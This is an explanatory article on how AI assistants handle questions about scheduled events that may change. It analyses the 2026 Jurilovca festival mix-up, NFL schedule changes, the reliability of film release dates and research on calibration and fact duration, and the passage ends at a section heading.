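# How AI assistants should answer questions about upcoming events whose details may change

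## What a question about an upcoming event asks

People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT what time a match starts, who will present an awards show, which players are in a squad and whether a festival is on this year. Each question is about a scheduled detail, which is a fact about an upcoming event that someone has announced and can still change. The detail's deciding source is the body that can set or change it. This is usually the league for a fixture list and the broadcaster for a presenter. For a village festival, it may well be the town hall.

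An answer about an upcoming event can be correct when the assistant gives it and wrong by the day of the event, because scheduled details can change, unlike the result of last year's cup final. The text the assistant relied on may also have been out of date already. A wrong answer matters more to someone who books a coach seat because of it than to someone who only wants to settle an argument.

### The festival at Jurilovca

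On the first weekend of September 2026, more than ten coaches and many private cars arrived in Jurilovca, a commune by the Danube Delta in Tulcea county, Romania. The passengers had come for the Lipovan Borscht Festival, which celebrates the sour fish soup of the Lipovans, a local minority of Russian descent, but there was no festival. Many visitors said they had checked with ChatGPT and that it had confirmed the festival.

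The visitors had some reason to expect a festival. The Hungarian daily Népszava's *Bekamuzott a ChatGPT egy halászléfesztivált Dobrudzsában, tömegek utaztak oda hiába* (2026), which relays a report by the news site Transtelex, says the event grew from a local party for 200 people in 2009 to one with 50,000 portions from 55 cauldrons in 2023. The town hall put attendance in September 2024 at 157,000 over two days.

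Nearly everything known about the weekend comes from a long Facebook post by the mayor, Eugen Ion. The town hall organises the festival, so Ion was speaking for the body that decides whether it takes place. Sîrbu (2026), in *Sute de turiști, induși în eroare de AI*, quotes the post's central line: "We did NOT announce the festival, so it is NOT taking place."

The travel agencies had told their customers otherwise. *Peste 10 autocare pline turiști au ajuns la un festival* (Brumă, 2026) prints an extract from the post, in which Ion says that agencies' posters for trips to the festival had circulated on social media since the start of the summer. Some gave a date at the end of August, others in early or mid-September. None of the agencies had phoned the town hall to check that the festival was on. When the town hall asked them to withdraw the offers, some apologised and some dropped the trips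 without apologising. A few insisted that they knew better than the organisers, citing the internet. The town hall missed other offers, and people bought them.

Ion's staff put the question to ChatGPT themselves. Sîrbu quotes Ion as saying it replied that yes, the festival was taking place "this weekend, 4-5 September". Those dates are odd for a weekend, since 4 and 5 September 2026 were a Friday and a Saturday. *Tulcea* (2026), by the radio station Europa FM, reports instead that the chatbot gave 4–5 September 2025, "the dates of last year's edition".

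That explanation does not fit the record, because there was no 2025 festival to take dates from. Agerpres, the national news agency, reported in *In Danube Delta, tourism meets debate* (June 2026) that Jurilovca had suspended the festival the year before for lack of money. Eventya's *Lipovenesc Borscht Festival from Jurilovca* (2025), an events-site page that drew on a town hall press release, had listed a 2025 festival, but for 6–7 September. ChatGPT's dates match neither that listing nor the 2026 weekend, and nobody has shown where they came from.

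Accounts also differ on whether the town hall had warned people. Sîrbu writes that it had announced there would be no festival in 2026, and so does the daily paper Adevărul's *Peste 10 autocare cu turiști au ajuns la Jurilovca pentru un festival* (2026). Ion is quoted as saying only that the town hall had not announced a festival, and that an event of that size could not have gone ahead without an official announcement. The difference matters for an assistant because a search can find a cancellation notice, but if none was published, somebody has to notice that an announcement that should exist by now is missing.

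The assistant should have looked for details like those published for Crișan, a village also in the delta. Its town hall did announce a fish-soup celebration that summer, and Țăndăreanu (2026), in *Chef Scărlătescu vine în Deltă la Sărbătoarea Borșului de Pește din Crișan*, gave the organiser, the edition number (the seventh) and dates that included the year, 28–29 August 2026. The agencies' posters for Jurilovca gave conflicting months.

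The number of people who made the trip is uncertain. Milutinović (2026), in *Pitali smo ChatGPT, rekao je da se održava* for the Serbian site Telegraf, put it at more than a hundred, Sîrbu and Brumă at hundreds, and Europa FM at thousands. Digi24's *Primarul din Jurilovca explică ce a făcut când s-a trezit cu turiștii* (2026), based on an interview with Ion, gives a count of ten to fifteen coaches, which is probably the firmest figure. At about fifty seats each, full coaches would have carried 500 to 750 people, so "more than a hundred" looks too low. "Thousands" is possible, but it would need several hundred cars as well. The OECD's incident database entry, *AI-Generated Misinformation Leads Tourists to Nonexistent Festival in Romania*, also gives "thousands". Its summary is labelled as AI-generated, and it blames "ChatGPT and other AI systems", although the mayor's post, as the Romanian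 press quotes it, names only ChatGPT.

Agencies were selling the trips to Jurilovca from early summer, and many visitors seem to have used ChatGPT as a second opinion. This is arguably more worrying than if the chatbot had suggested the trip itself, because somebody who checks a doubtful poster is being careful, and a confident wrong answer at that point removes the doubt that might have led to a phone call.

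### The schedule and the future

Suppose a user asks on Sunday when Saturday's match starts, and the assistant replies, "It's at 8 pm." The reply can contain two claims. The first is that the match is currently listed for 8 pm, which anyone can check on Sunday in the league's fixture list. The second is that the match will start at 8 pm, a prediction that nobody can check before Saturday evening. If the league announces a new start time on Wednesday, the first claim was still true when the assistant made it, but the second was false.

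English grammar blurs the difference between what is planned and what will happen. English speakers use the present tense in "The Red Sox play the Yankees tomorrow", but find "The Red Sox beat the Yankees tomorrow" odd. Linguists call sentences like the first futurates. Bridget Copley argues in *The Plan's the Thing* (2008) that a speaker who uses a futurate assumes that somebody, the "director", has the power to bring the event about, and asserts that the director is committed to doing so. A league can commit itself to holding a game but not normally to the result, so the second sentence sounds wrong unless the speaker means that somebody has fixed the match.

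A plan also holds for a period separate from the time of the event. We can say "Until Monday the Red Sox were playing tomorrow" because the plan ended on Monday, even though the game was set for tomorrow.

Copley's two conditions separate the mistakes at Jurilovca. The town hall had the power to hold a festival but no commitment to hold one, while the agencies were committed to running their coaches but had no power over the festival. An agency could truthfully tell a customer "the coach leaves at six on Saturday", but it had no authority to say "the festival is on". ChatGPT's answer, which Ion reports in the Romanian present tense, had the form of a statement about the organiser's plan, but the organiser had no such plan.

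The difference between what the schedule lists and what will happen matters little for a match this evening, since most fixtures go ahead as listed. It matters more when the event is further off or the organiser often changes things. The user mostly cares about what will happen, because they want to be in the right place at the right time, but the assistant can at best verify the schedule. It therefore also has to judge how likely the schedule is to change.

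Database designers faced a similar problem. In *A Taxonomy of Time in Databases* (1985), Richard Snodgrass and Ilsoo Ahn separated valid time, when a fact holds in the world, from transaction time, when the database recorded it. A schedule needs both. Suppose, for example, that a league records the following kick-off times for a match on Saturday 19 December 2026.

| Date of the league's entry | Kick-off on 19 December |
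|---|---|
| 3 July | 3 pm |
| 18 November | 8 pm |
| 10 December | 5.30 pm |

All three rows are for the same evening, but the league wrote them at different times. If the database overwrites old entries, only the last row survives, and somebody who looks back after the match will conclude that an assistant was wrong to say on 6 December that it would start at 8 pm. If the database keeps the dates of entry, that person can see that 8 pm was the correct listing on 6 December. The assistant was right about the schedule, but anyone who took its answer as a forecast would have arrived two and a half hours late.

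### Four dates on one line

To judge an answer like this one needs four dates. The knowledge cutoff is the date after which a model's training data contains little or nothing. The evidence date is the moment at which somebody wrote or last confirmed the source on which the assistant relies. Then come the query date, when the user asks, and the date of the event itself. For the invented match they might fall like this:

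31 March (knowledge cutoff) → 20 November (evidence date) → 6 December (query date) → 19 December (event)

Here the assistant has found an article of 20 November that gives the kick-off as 8 pm. The question came sixteen days later, and the league could have moved the match in that time. The staleness risk is the chance that a detail has already changed since the evidence date. The match is another thirteen days after the question, a gap called the lead time. A detail that is correct now could still change during the lead time, and the chance of this is the revision risk.

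In the example, the article was still accurate on 6 December, so the problem came entirely from the change on 10 December. If the assistant had relied on an article from 1 November, it would have answered 3 pm, which would have been stale before the user read it.

The main reason to distinguish the two risks is that they call for different treatment. An assistant can nearly eliminate staleness risk by checking the deciding source when the user asks. Checking cannot remove revision risk, because the change has not happened yet. The assistant can estimate this risk from how often comparable details have changed in the past and tell the user about it, but only time removes it. A user who asks an hour before kick-off faces very little revision risk, but may still face a lot of staleness risk if the assistant relies on an old page. A user who asks six months ahead may face a lot of revision risk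 even if the assistant has just checked the league's website.

Jurilovca provides an example of each risk and one that fits neither. Eventya's listing for 6–7 September 2025 was presumably accurate when the site published it. Someone who read it before the town hall suspended that year's festival faced revision risk, while someone who read it afterwards had stale information. The agencies' 2026 posters fit neither risk because they were false from the day they appeared, as the organiser had never set any details that could change. Using a recent source does not protect against this kind of error, since a poster from last week would have been as wrong as one from June.

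The visitors could hardly have worked any of this out from the reply they got. According to Ion, it gave only one of the four dates, that of the event, and didn't indicate how old the information was.

### Which details can change

The scheduled details that people ask about are mostly of six kinds:

- whether the event happens at all
- its date
- its starting time
- its place
- the people in it, such as hosts, performers, speakers or squad members
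- the channel or service that carries it

The details of an event can change independently. A singer can drop out of a concert that keeps its date and hall, and a match can switch channels without any change at the stadium. Different people or organisations can also decide different details of the same event. A national coach picks the squad, the competition's organiser sets the venue, and the broadcaster decides who presents the programme. An assistant that has confirmed an event's date has therefore not confirmed its line-up.

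The other items on the list depend on the first. Someone who asks "When is the Jurilovca festival this year?" assumes there is one, and an assistant that supplies a date accepts that assumption. The agencies seem to have done the same, each settling on a date without checking with the organiser that the festival was taking place. They also had little basis for guessing the date, since the festival was held on 21–22 September in 2024 but listed for 6–7 September in 2025, about two weeks earlier in the month.

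### Answering from memory or from search

One of the two ways an assistant can answer is from memory. Its language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to continue text plausibly, produces the answer from regularities it learned in training, which are not stored as dated records. If hundreds of articles from 2009 to 2024 describe a soup festival at Jurilovca each September, "yes, in September" is a likely continuation of a question about September 2026, even though no text in the training data concerns 2026. The evidence date of such an answer can be no later than the knowledge cutoff. It is often much earlier, and the model usually cannot recover it.

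When the assistant searches, software sends a query to a search engine and gives the model text from the resulting pages to use in its answer. That text may be as recent as this morning, or it may come from an undated poster or a listing for last year's event. The model still has to work out which year a page refers to and whether its publisher was in a position to know the details.

ChatGPT could have produced the wrong answer about Jurilovca either from memory or by searching the web. According to Népszava, the agencies' blunder probably misled the AI. *Rengeteg turista jelent meg egy, a ChatGPT által meghirdetett halfesztiválon*, from the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus, makes the same link more firmly and blames the adverts that the village had failed to get withdrawn. That is plausible if ChatGPT searched the web. If it answered from memory, the adverts of summer 2026 had probably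 appeared too late to influence it, and the festival's long history would be the better explanation. Neither article gives a transcript or names the version of ChatGPT, so it is unclear which happened. The remedy differs, because an assistant that failed to search needs to search, while one that searched and relied on a poster needs better judgement about sources.

### What calibration means

On either route, the assistant will be more sure of some answers than others. Calibration is how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If an assistant attaches 90% confidence to each of fifty statements, about forty-five of them should turn out true. Because calibration is measured over many answers, one wrong answer about one festival cannot show that an assistant is badly calibrated, although a flat "yes" implies that there is no chance of error.

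When an assistant states its confidence in a scheduled detail, one has to ask whether it means that the detail is currently listed or that the event will go ahead as listed. Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions about kick-off times two weeks ahead. For each, it gives 95% confidence that the time it names is the one currently listed, and also 95% that the match will start at that time. A check on the day of the questions finds that 95 of the 100 times match the leagues' lists. Over the next fortnight the leagues move 8 of those 95 matches, and none of the five wrong times turns out to be right, so 87 matches start when the assistant said they would. The assistant was well calibrated about the schedule but overconfident about the future by eight percentage points, because it treated the risk of revision as zero. It could have corrected this by giving 87% for the second claim, without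 any new information about particular matches.

Such a repair would make the assistant's stated probabilities accurate on average, but it would not tell a user which matches were likely to move. To do that, the assistant has to give a lower probability of going ahead as planned to matches that are more likely to move, and a higher one to the rest. This would also improve its results on measures such as the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated probability and outcome.

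## How likely an announced detail is to change

An assistant needs to estimate how likely each fixture is to change before it can give a tentative one a lower probability than a firm one. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics about how long things last, offers a simple model for this. Most of the model's inputs are easy to find, but the rate at which details change is harder.

### A model with three factors

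A listed detail holds on the day if the source was right when somebody wrote it, the detail has not changed since, and it does not change before the event. Multiplying the three chances gives:

P(detail holds on the day) = c × exp(−h × a) × exp(−(h₁t₁ + h₂t₂ + …))

Here c is the chance that the source was right at the evidence date, and a is the age of the source when the user asks. The hazard rate, h, is the rate at which details that have not yet changed change. The last factor divides the lead time into periods of length t₁, t₂ and so on, each with its own hazard rate, because details are more likely to change at some times than at others.

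A hazard rate of 0.05 a week means that about five in every hundred unchanged details will change in the coming week. After two weeks, 0.95 × 0.95 of them, or 90.25%, remain unchanged. The exponential applies the rate continuously rather than once a week, and gives 90.5%. The difference hardly matters at rates this low, but the exponential also works for part-weeks and lets you add exponents.

Suppose a user asks about the date of a concert eight weeks away, and the assistant has a two-week-old article that was certainly right when it was published. Assume that such dates change at a rate of 0.05 a week until two weeks before the concert, and 0.01 a week after that.

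| Factor | Working | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Source right when written | assumed | 1 |
| No change in the past two weeks | exp(−0.05 × 2) | 0.905 |
| No change in the next eight weeks | exp(−(0.05 × 6 + 0.01 × 2)) | 0.726 |
| Date holds on the day | 1 × 0.905 × 0.726 | 0.66 |

If the assistant checks the organiser's website and finds the same date, the second factor becomes 1 and the probability that the date holds rises to 0.73. If it finds a new date, that date also has a 0.73 chance of holding. The probability is no higher in either case because checking removes the risk that the assistant's information is out of date, but the organiser could still change the date later.

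The first factor can outweigh the rest. The town hall at Jurilovca had never set a date, so the first factor was zero for the travel agencies' posters, and the product was zero whatever the other factors were.

The result is also sensitive to the hazard rates. Doubling every rate in the example would lower the result for the old article from 0.66 to 0.43, and halving every rate would raise it to 0.81. An assistant that guesses a rate could easily be wrong by that much.

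The better way to estimate the rate is to count changes between schedule snapshots, which are saved copies of what the deciding source showed on a given date. If 200 fixtures are followed for two weeks, or about 400 fixture-weeks, and 20 changes occur, the estimated hazard rate is 0.05 a week. That estimate is still quite uncertain, since the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.08.

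### Change windows and lock dates

The formula allows the rate to differ between periods, but within each period it assumes that a change is equally likely on every day. Many organisers instead make changes on particular days, under rules they publish in advance.

The National Football League (NFL), the top professional league in American football, has unusually explicit rules. It draws up its timetable before the season and then moves some games so that the national evening broadcasts show teams that are playing well. The NFL's *2026 Flexible Scheduling Procedures and Scheduling for Week 18* gives these windows and notice periods:

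| Evening slot | Weeks in which the league may swap the game | Notice before the game |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday | 5–10 (at most twice), 11–17 (any week) | 12 days up to Week 13, then generally 6 |
| Monday | 12–17 (any week) | 12 days |
| Thursday | 13–17 (at most twice) | generally 21 days |

Only a Sunday afternoon game can move into an evening slot, and the game it replaces goes to Sunday afternoon. The league can also shift afternoon games between 1 pm and 4.05 or 4.25 pm, Eastern Time. The end of each notice period is a lock date, after which the organiser has promised not to change the detail by choice.

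The league used these rules on Tuesday 17 November 2026. It had given the evening slot on Sunday 29 November to the New England Patriots' visit to the Los Angeles Chargers. By mid-November the Patriots had lost three of their last four games and their quarterback had injured an ankle, while the Chargers had won one game out of nine (Barbosa, 2026, *NFL makes massive Week 12 schedule changes to post-Thanksgiving slate*). The league gave the slot to the Las Vegas Raiders and the Cleveland Browns instead, moving their game from 1 pm to 8.20 pm. The Patriots' game moved to 4.05 pm, and Tennessee's game against Jacksonville moved from 4.05 pm to 1 pm (Inquisitr, 2026, *NFL moves Raiders-Browns to Sunday Night Football in Week 12*). The decision changed three kick-off times twelve days before the games, on the last day the rules allowed. The NFL's press release, *Week 12 Flex Scheduling*, presents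 the new timetable as final.

A constant hazard rate would have been badly wrong for this game. Barbosa cites a reporter who noted that it was the first evening game the league had moved all season. Sunday-night changes had been possible since Week 5, so the league had made one in eight weeks, which gives a rough one-in-eight chance that it will move any given Sunday-night game. Spread evenly over the twelve weeks before 29 November, that is a hazard of about 0.011 a week. On 16 November, with thirteen days to go, this rate gives the listed game a 98% chance of keeping its slot. On 18 November, it gives the new game the same 98%.

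The decision fell between those two dates, so somebody who knew the rules would have put the chance that the announced detail would hold at 87.5% on the 16th, or less after looking at the Patriots' results, and close to 100% on the 18th. An assistant can account for this by multiplying the formula by (1 − p) for each decision date still ahead, where p is the chance of a change on that date. The exponential is then needed only for changes that can come at any time.

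The notice period also depends on the week. On 1 December the league moved Kansas City's game at Cincinnati to 1 pm (Simmons, 2026, *NFL moves Chiefs-Bengals to 1 p.m. ET on Sunday of Week 14*). The game is on 13 December (Chiari, 2026, *NFL Announces Schedule Change for Mahomes, Chiefs vs. Burrow, Bengals*), so this change also came twelve days ahead. But from Week 14 the league generally has until six days before a Sunday to choose the evening game. If a user asks on 5 December about a game on the 13th, one decision date remains, 7 December. The assistant should give a surer answer on 8 December because that date has passed, even if nothing about the game has changed.

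Lock dates can also change. Sports Illustrated's *NFL Owners Vote to Change Flex Rules Over Thursday Night Football Schedule* reports that the owners cut the notice for moving Thursday games from 28 days to 21. An assistant that had learned the old rule would treat a Thursday game as settled a week too early. When the owners voted, the league had used the rule only once in two years, to move Cleveland's game at Cincinnati from 19 to 22 December. That change would have mattered more to a fan with a hotel booking than the one in November, which left all three games on the same day.

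Some details of an announced event have not been set yet. The NFL does not assign days and times to its Week 18 games until Week 17 is over. It also initially left four Week 17 games without a day or time and promised to schedule them immediately after Week 15 at the latest. An assistant can't estimate the chance that a time will hold before one is listed, but it can give the possible slots and the date by which the league will choose.

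A lock date covers only the changes an organiser chooses to make. Injuries and bad weather can still force a change, and for some details most of the risk comes just before the event. A team may name its starting quarterback on Wednesday and lose him to an injury in training on Friday, and nobody can forecast a storm two months ahead. In the concert example the hazard rate fell in the last fortnight, which is reasonable for a date, but for a starting line-up or an outdoor event it should probably rise.

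### What happened to film release dates

Film studios announce opening dates long in advance and often change them, so cinema is one of the few fields where the reliability of announced dates has been measured. *How far in advance are movie release dates announced?*, by Follows, draws on 11,560 announcements of US release dates over fifteen years and analyses the 79% that named an exact day. Dates that a studio announced within a month of release were right 97% of the time, compared with only 45% for dates announced a year ahead.

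If dates are equally likely to change in any week, 45% surviving after 52 weeks implies that about 1.5% of the remaining dates change each week. About 97% would then survive two weeks, which agrees with the first figure if the announcements made within a month came about two weeks ahead on average. A film date that the assistant has just confirmed, eight weeks before the opening, would have about an 88% chance of holding, compared with 73% for the concert under the rates assumed for it.

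A constant rate fits less well further out. It predicts that only about 20% of dates announced two years ahead would be right, but Follows found that the curve flattens beyond one year. The explanation offered is that nearly all such early dates come from major studios, which can plan that far ahead and deter rivals from opening the same weekend. Almost a quarter of films announce their exact date less than a month before opening, and these tend to be small releases. The 0.015 is therefore an average over a changing mix of films, and an assistant that knows a film's distributor should be able to improve on it.

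An assistant can also consider which other films are opening. Einav (2002), in *Seasonality and Competition in Time*, found that distributors settled on a specific date five to six months ahead on average and then often changed it, mostly for strategic reasons and usually by no more than a month. A film takes almost 40% of its box office in its first week, so a distributor has good reason to avoid a crowded weekend. Research summarised in ZEW's *Strategic Change of a Movie’s Release Date Drives up Sales* likewise found that changes were likely when several other strong films were due in the same week. If a user asks about a film with a big rival opening on the same Friday, the assistant should be less confident in the date than the average rate of changes suggests.

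In three-quarters of the revisions that Follows examined, the new date was later than the old one. Moves to an earlier date can still surprise people. On 18 August 2024, the distributor Searchlight moved *A Complete Unknown* from Christmas Day 2025 to Christmas Day 2024, according to The Numbers' *Theatrical Release Changes for the Week Ending August 18, 2024* (2024). Weekly logs like this give the old date, the new date and the day of the announcement. Estimating a hazard rate also requires a list of the films whose dates did not change that week.

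An average also hides shocks that affect many events at once. During the Covid-19 pandemic, almost every big film's release date moved, and in 2021 the average gap between a film's first announced date and its actual release rose above 500 days. If an assistant gives each of a hundred films an 88% chance of keeping its date, about twelve should move in an ordinary year, but most could move in a year like 2020. A rate estimated from the 2010s would not have reflected that risk.

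### Predicting how long a fact will last

For most of the things people ask about, nobody has counted how often details change. An alternative is to train a model to estimate, from the wording of a fact, how long it is likely to stay true. *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts* (Zhang and Choi, 2023) introduced this task, called fact-duration prediction.

In one study, researchers asked two question-answering systems whose knowledge ended in 2018 a set of 322 questions as if it were 2021. One system, T5, answered from memory, and the other, DPR, looked up passages in a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The answers to 157 of the questions had changed since 2018. T5's accuracy fell from 36% when measured against the 2018 answers to 17.4% against the 2021 answers, and DPR's fell from 37.9% to 17.1%. Neither system could detect these changes, so both remained far too confident.

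Zhang and Choi then trained a separate small language model on facts with known durations, mostly from Wikidata, a public database. Given a statement followed by the word "lasting" and two blanks, the model assigned a probability to each of thirteen durations. They adjusted an answer's confidence by multiplying it by the total probability of all durations at least as long as the gap between 2018 and 2021. This total replaces exp(−h × a) as the factor that multiplies c.

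They measured the effect with expected calibration error, which sorts answers into ten groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. They reported a reduction of 50–60%, but their detailed results are slightly less favourable. The error fell from 0.265 to 0.131 for T5, a cut of 51%, and from 0.433 to 0.235 for DPR, a cut of 46%. An "oracle" that knew exactly which answers had changed cut the error by 56% and 60%, which is closer to the upper end of the reported range.

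Much of the gain came from lowering confidence on every question. When Zhang and Choi spread the same total reduction evenly across all questions, the error still fell to 0.180 for T5, nearly two-thirds of the full improvement, and to 0.259 for DPR, almost nine-tenths. The duration estimates also helped, but they were only moderately good at identifying which answers had changed.

The predicted durations were also coarse. About 65% were within three years of the truth, compared with 11% for a baseline that always guessed the average. That is precise enough to help with a question about who runs a company, but not with whether a kick-off time will change before Saturday. The test also covered only one gap, from 2018 to 2021. The method ignored when each fact became true, so it would have rated a mayor in the last month of a four-year term as likely to stay in office as one who had just started.

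*Chronocept* (2025), a later framework, describes how long information stays valid as a continuous probability curve. Three numbers set the curve's position, its width and how far it leans to one side. This suits scheduled details better than thirteen fixed durations, because a curve can in principle drop steeply around a decision date. One smooth curve would still fit the NFL's rules poorly, since they create several such dates in a season.

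### Whether language models can tell what will change

A simpler task is to decide whether the answer to a question can change at all. *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (Pletenev, Marina and colleagues, 2025) presents 4,757 questions in seven languages, most of them real queries to an AI chat assistant. Linguists labelled each question "evergreen", meaning its answer stays the same, or "mutable". A small classifier trained on these labels scored 0.906 on F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The best general language model tested, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.875, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 0.807, and random guessing scored 0.637.

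Pletenev and colleagues also tested whether models are less certain of answers that can change. They measured how evenly each model spread its probability over possible next words and compared this with the labels. The correlations were weak, between 0.17 and 0.35. A model may therefore produce last year's festival date with as little uncertainty as the boiling point of water, so an assistant cannot rely on the model's uncertainty to show that a detail may have changed.

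Nearly every detail of an upcoming event is mutable, so the two-way label is of limited use. The assistant needs to know how soon a detail is likely to change. *How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) presents RecencyQA, a set of 4,031 questions released in March 2026, with twelve classes for the expected time until the answer changes, from "within an hour" to "never". Of these questions, 2,910 are stationary, meaning their class stays the same, and 1,121 have a class that depends on the context. For example, the leader of the Olympic medal table can change within hours during the Games but cannot change between them.

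The best of six language models, Google's Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, chose the right class 52% of the time after seeing a few worked examples. It was right or one class out 79% of the time. An error of one class can matter a lot. If details in the "a month" class last four weeks on average, they have a 61% chance of surviving the next fortnight. If those in the next class up, "a few months", last thirteen weeks on average, their chance is 86%.

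Piryani and colleagues also gave Gemma the same question in two contexts that called for different classes. It chose the right class about 47% of the time in the first context and 45% in the second, but was right in both for only 14.8% of the questions. If the two results were independent, that figure would have been about 21%. This suggests that Gemma tended to choose the same class for a question whatever the context. That is a serious weakness for questions about schedules, because the right hazard rate for an NFL game depends heavily on whether its lock date has passed.

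These results have limits. Llama 3.3, another language model, wrote nearly half of the original questions and all of the labels for how soon answers change. It labelled each question thirteen times, and Piryani and colleagues took the most common class. They counted a question as context-dependent if its thirteen labels varied at all, although some of that variation may have been noise. Six graduate students who checked 240 questions agreed with the time labels 76% of the time, so part of Gemma's apparent error may be error in the labels. The six models tested were all open, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Three commercial models helped label the questions, but Piryani and colleagues did not test them, so the 52% is weak evidence about the assistants that most people use.

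A more basic problem with using any of these datasets to estimate revision risk is that an answer about events can change either because an organiser revises its plans or because the event takes place and the next one replaces it. For example, Pletenev and colleagues list the question of which city is hosting the next Winter Olympics as changeable. The answer changed from Beijing to Milan because the Beijing Games had taken place. RecencyQA similarly treats the date of the World Technology Summit as changing every year, which doesn't show how often the organisers move a summit after announcing it. A model could therefore learn to label such questions perfectly without being able to predict whether this year's date will change.

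Schedule snapshots would separate the two cases, because they show whether the organiser changed the entry for the same event. When the organiser publishes the periods in which it may make changes, as the NFL does, the assistant can work out which decisions are still to come without a learned estimate.

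## When to search, and knowing what day it is

Before an assistant answers a question about an upcoming event, it has to decide whether to search or answer from memory. To decide, it first needs today's date, since without it the assistant can't tell which day "this Saturday" refers to. It then has to work out whether the event is over or still to come, and whether anything from its training could answer the question.

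### Reading today's date

A language model has no clock, so the software around it has to supply the date, usually in the system prompt, the instructions that a company puts before the user's first message. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives the 1 September prompt for a Claude model, which includes a placeholder that the software replaces with the current date and time. The placeholder appears only once, near the end. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, attributes this to caching, which lets the provider process the fixed text before the placeholder once and reuse the result.

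Other companies can build assistants on Claude through an interface called the API. Anthropic's *System prompts* says that updates to its prompts do not apply to the API, so a developer who builds an events assistant this way should supply the date. If the software inserts the date only at the start of a conversation, a user who opens a chat on Monday and returns on Thursday may ask about "tomorrow" and get an answer about Tuesday.

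In January 2026, somebody asked Google whether 2027 was next year. AI Overview, the AI-written summary above Google's search results, gave 2026 as next year. Storyboard18's *Google AI Overview wrongly states 2026 is next year, Elon Musk reponds* (2026) reports that Google then seemed to have switched off the summary for that question, but that adding the words "AI Overview" to it brought the error back. About a week later, Landymore (2026), in *Google's AI Insists That Next Year Is Not 2027*, got an answer that gave the current year as 2026, next year as 2028 and the year after that as 2027.

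Supplying the date would have prevented the error that Storyboard18 describes, but AI Overview already had the right year when it put 2028 before 2027. Landymore also tried ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which both began by denying that 2027 was next year and then corrected themselves. Claude's reply included the full date, 15 January 2026, so it had the information it needed. A model writes its reply from beginning to end, and one that opens with "no" may have answered before working out which year comes next. Google's Gemini 3 model got the question right, so the mistake is avoidable. Android Authority (2025) reported in May that Google had fixed an earlier wrong-year error in AI Overview. It is safer to have ordinary calendar code turn "next Saturday" into a date before the model answers.

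Getting the year wrong is especially harmful when a question is about an annual event. An assistant that mistook 2026 for 2025 would have searched for the 2025 festival at Jurilovca and found an events site's listing for 6–7 September, which would have looked like a good answer. Time zones can cause a similar but smaller problem. The Raiders–Browns game that the NFL moved to 8.20 pm Eastern Time on Sunday 29 November started at 1.20 am on Monday in London, so a fan there who asked on Sunday morning whether the game was "today" needed the London start time as well as the American date.

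### Placing the event before or after today

Once the assistant has the date, it can compare the event with both today and its own knowledge cutoff. Anthropic puts the cutoff of Claude Fable 5.1 at the end of June 2026. For a question asked on 6 December 2026, that gives the following cases:

| When the event takes place | What memory can hold | What to look up |
|---|---|---|
| Up to the end of June 2026 | Possibly the result | Nothing, unless in doubt |
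| July to 5 December 2026 | At most an old plan | The result |
| 6 December 2026 or later | At most an old plan | The current schedule |

Models in use at the same time can have very different cutoffs. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives a cutoff of July 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5, which the company's September prompt still listed among its most recent models. By 6 December 2026, Haiku 4.5's training data was at least sixteen months old, compared with five months for Fable 5.1.

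An assistant should never report a result for an event that has not started. In July 2026 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase sent an AI-generated alert that Norway had beaten Brazil 3–2 at the football World Cup. The match had not started, according to PYMNTS's *An AI Told Millions Norway Won. The Match Hadn't Started* (2026). Norway later won 2–1, according to FIFA's *Post Match Summary Report* (2026). The OECD's *Coinbase AI System Sends False World Cup Result Notification* reports that the alert misled users of Coinbase's prediction market, where people trade on the outcomes of events.

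A simple check outside the language model would have stopped the alert. The match kicked off at 16:00, and a football match lasts at least 105 minutes including half-time, so nobody could have had a final score before 17:45. Software can compare the clock with the fixture list and hold back any result that arrives too early. Nobody can offer more than a forecast before the event. PYMNTS contrasts the alert with a forecast by the sports-data firm Opta, which ran 25,000 simulations and gave Norway a 6.6% chance of winning the tournament as the quarter-finals approached.

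Chatbots made the same mistake in February 2024. TechCrunch reported that Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot were describing that year's Super Bowl, the NFL's championship game, as finished before the teams had played it. Gemini gave Kansas City as the winner, and Copilot gave San Francisco, 24–21. Copilot cited web pages for its answer, so access to search did not prevent the error.

### When a search pays

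An assistant can answer a question about an upcoming event from memory if a rule fixes the detail. For example, US law puts the next presidential election on 7 November 2028, and an assistant can work that out without searching. Few of the details people ask about are fixed this way. A squad, a presenter or a kick-off time depends on somebody's decision, and the model may have learned about an earlier decision or none at all. Pletenev and colleagues found that a model's uncertainty is only weakly related to whether an answer can change, so the event's date is a better guide to whether to search than how sure the model seems.

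Whether to search also depends on what a mistake would cost. A search pays when it reduces the expected loss by more than the search costs:

(error from memory − error after searching) × loss from a wrong answer > cost of searching

The loss from a wrong answer and the burden of a search have to be measured in the same unit, such as minutes of the user's time. Suppose a search takes 1 minute and cuts the chance of a wrong answer from 0.4 to 0.1. A wrong answer would waste 50 minutes for a user who travels to a festival relying on it, but only 1 minute for a user who is just curious.

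| | Planning a trip | Idle curiosity |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss from memory | 0.4 × 50 = 20 | 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 |
| Expected loss after searching | 0.1 × 50 = 5 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 |
| Fall in expected loss | 15 | 0.3 |
| Cost of searching | 1 | 1 |
| Search? | Yes | No |

The assistant seldom knows which of these users is asking. If it estimates the probability that the user will travel as q, the expected loss from a wrong answer is 50q + (1 − q), or 1 + 49q. Searching is worthwhile when 0.3 × (1 + 49q) is greater than 1, or when q is above about 0.048. On these numbers, the assistant should search even if only one in twenty users will act on the answer.

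Whether to search depends partly on how much the search would reduce the error. If the user asks a second question about the same match five minutes later, the assistant already has the league's page, so another search would add almost nothing, even if a lot depended on the answer.

An error of 0.1 after searching is realistic for simple facts. Chandler (*Google AI Overviews*, 2026) reports that the start-up Oumi ran 4,326 Google searches and found AI Overview accurate 91% of the time with Gemini 3. Those questions had fixed answers, but for an upcoming event the error also includes the revision risk.

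### How well assistants find new facts

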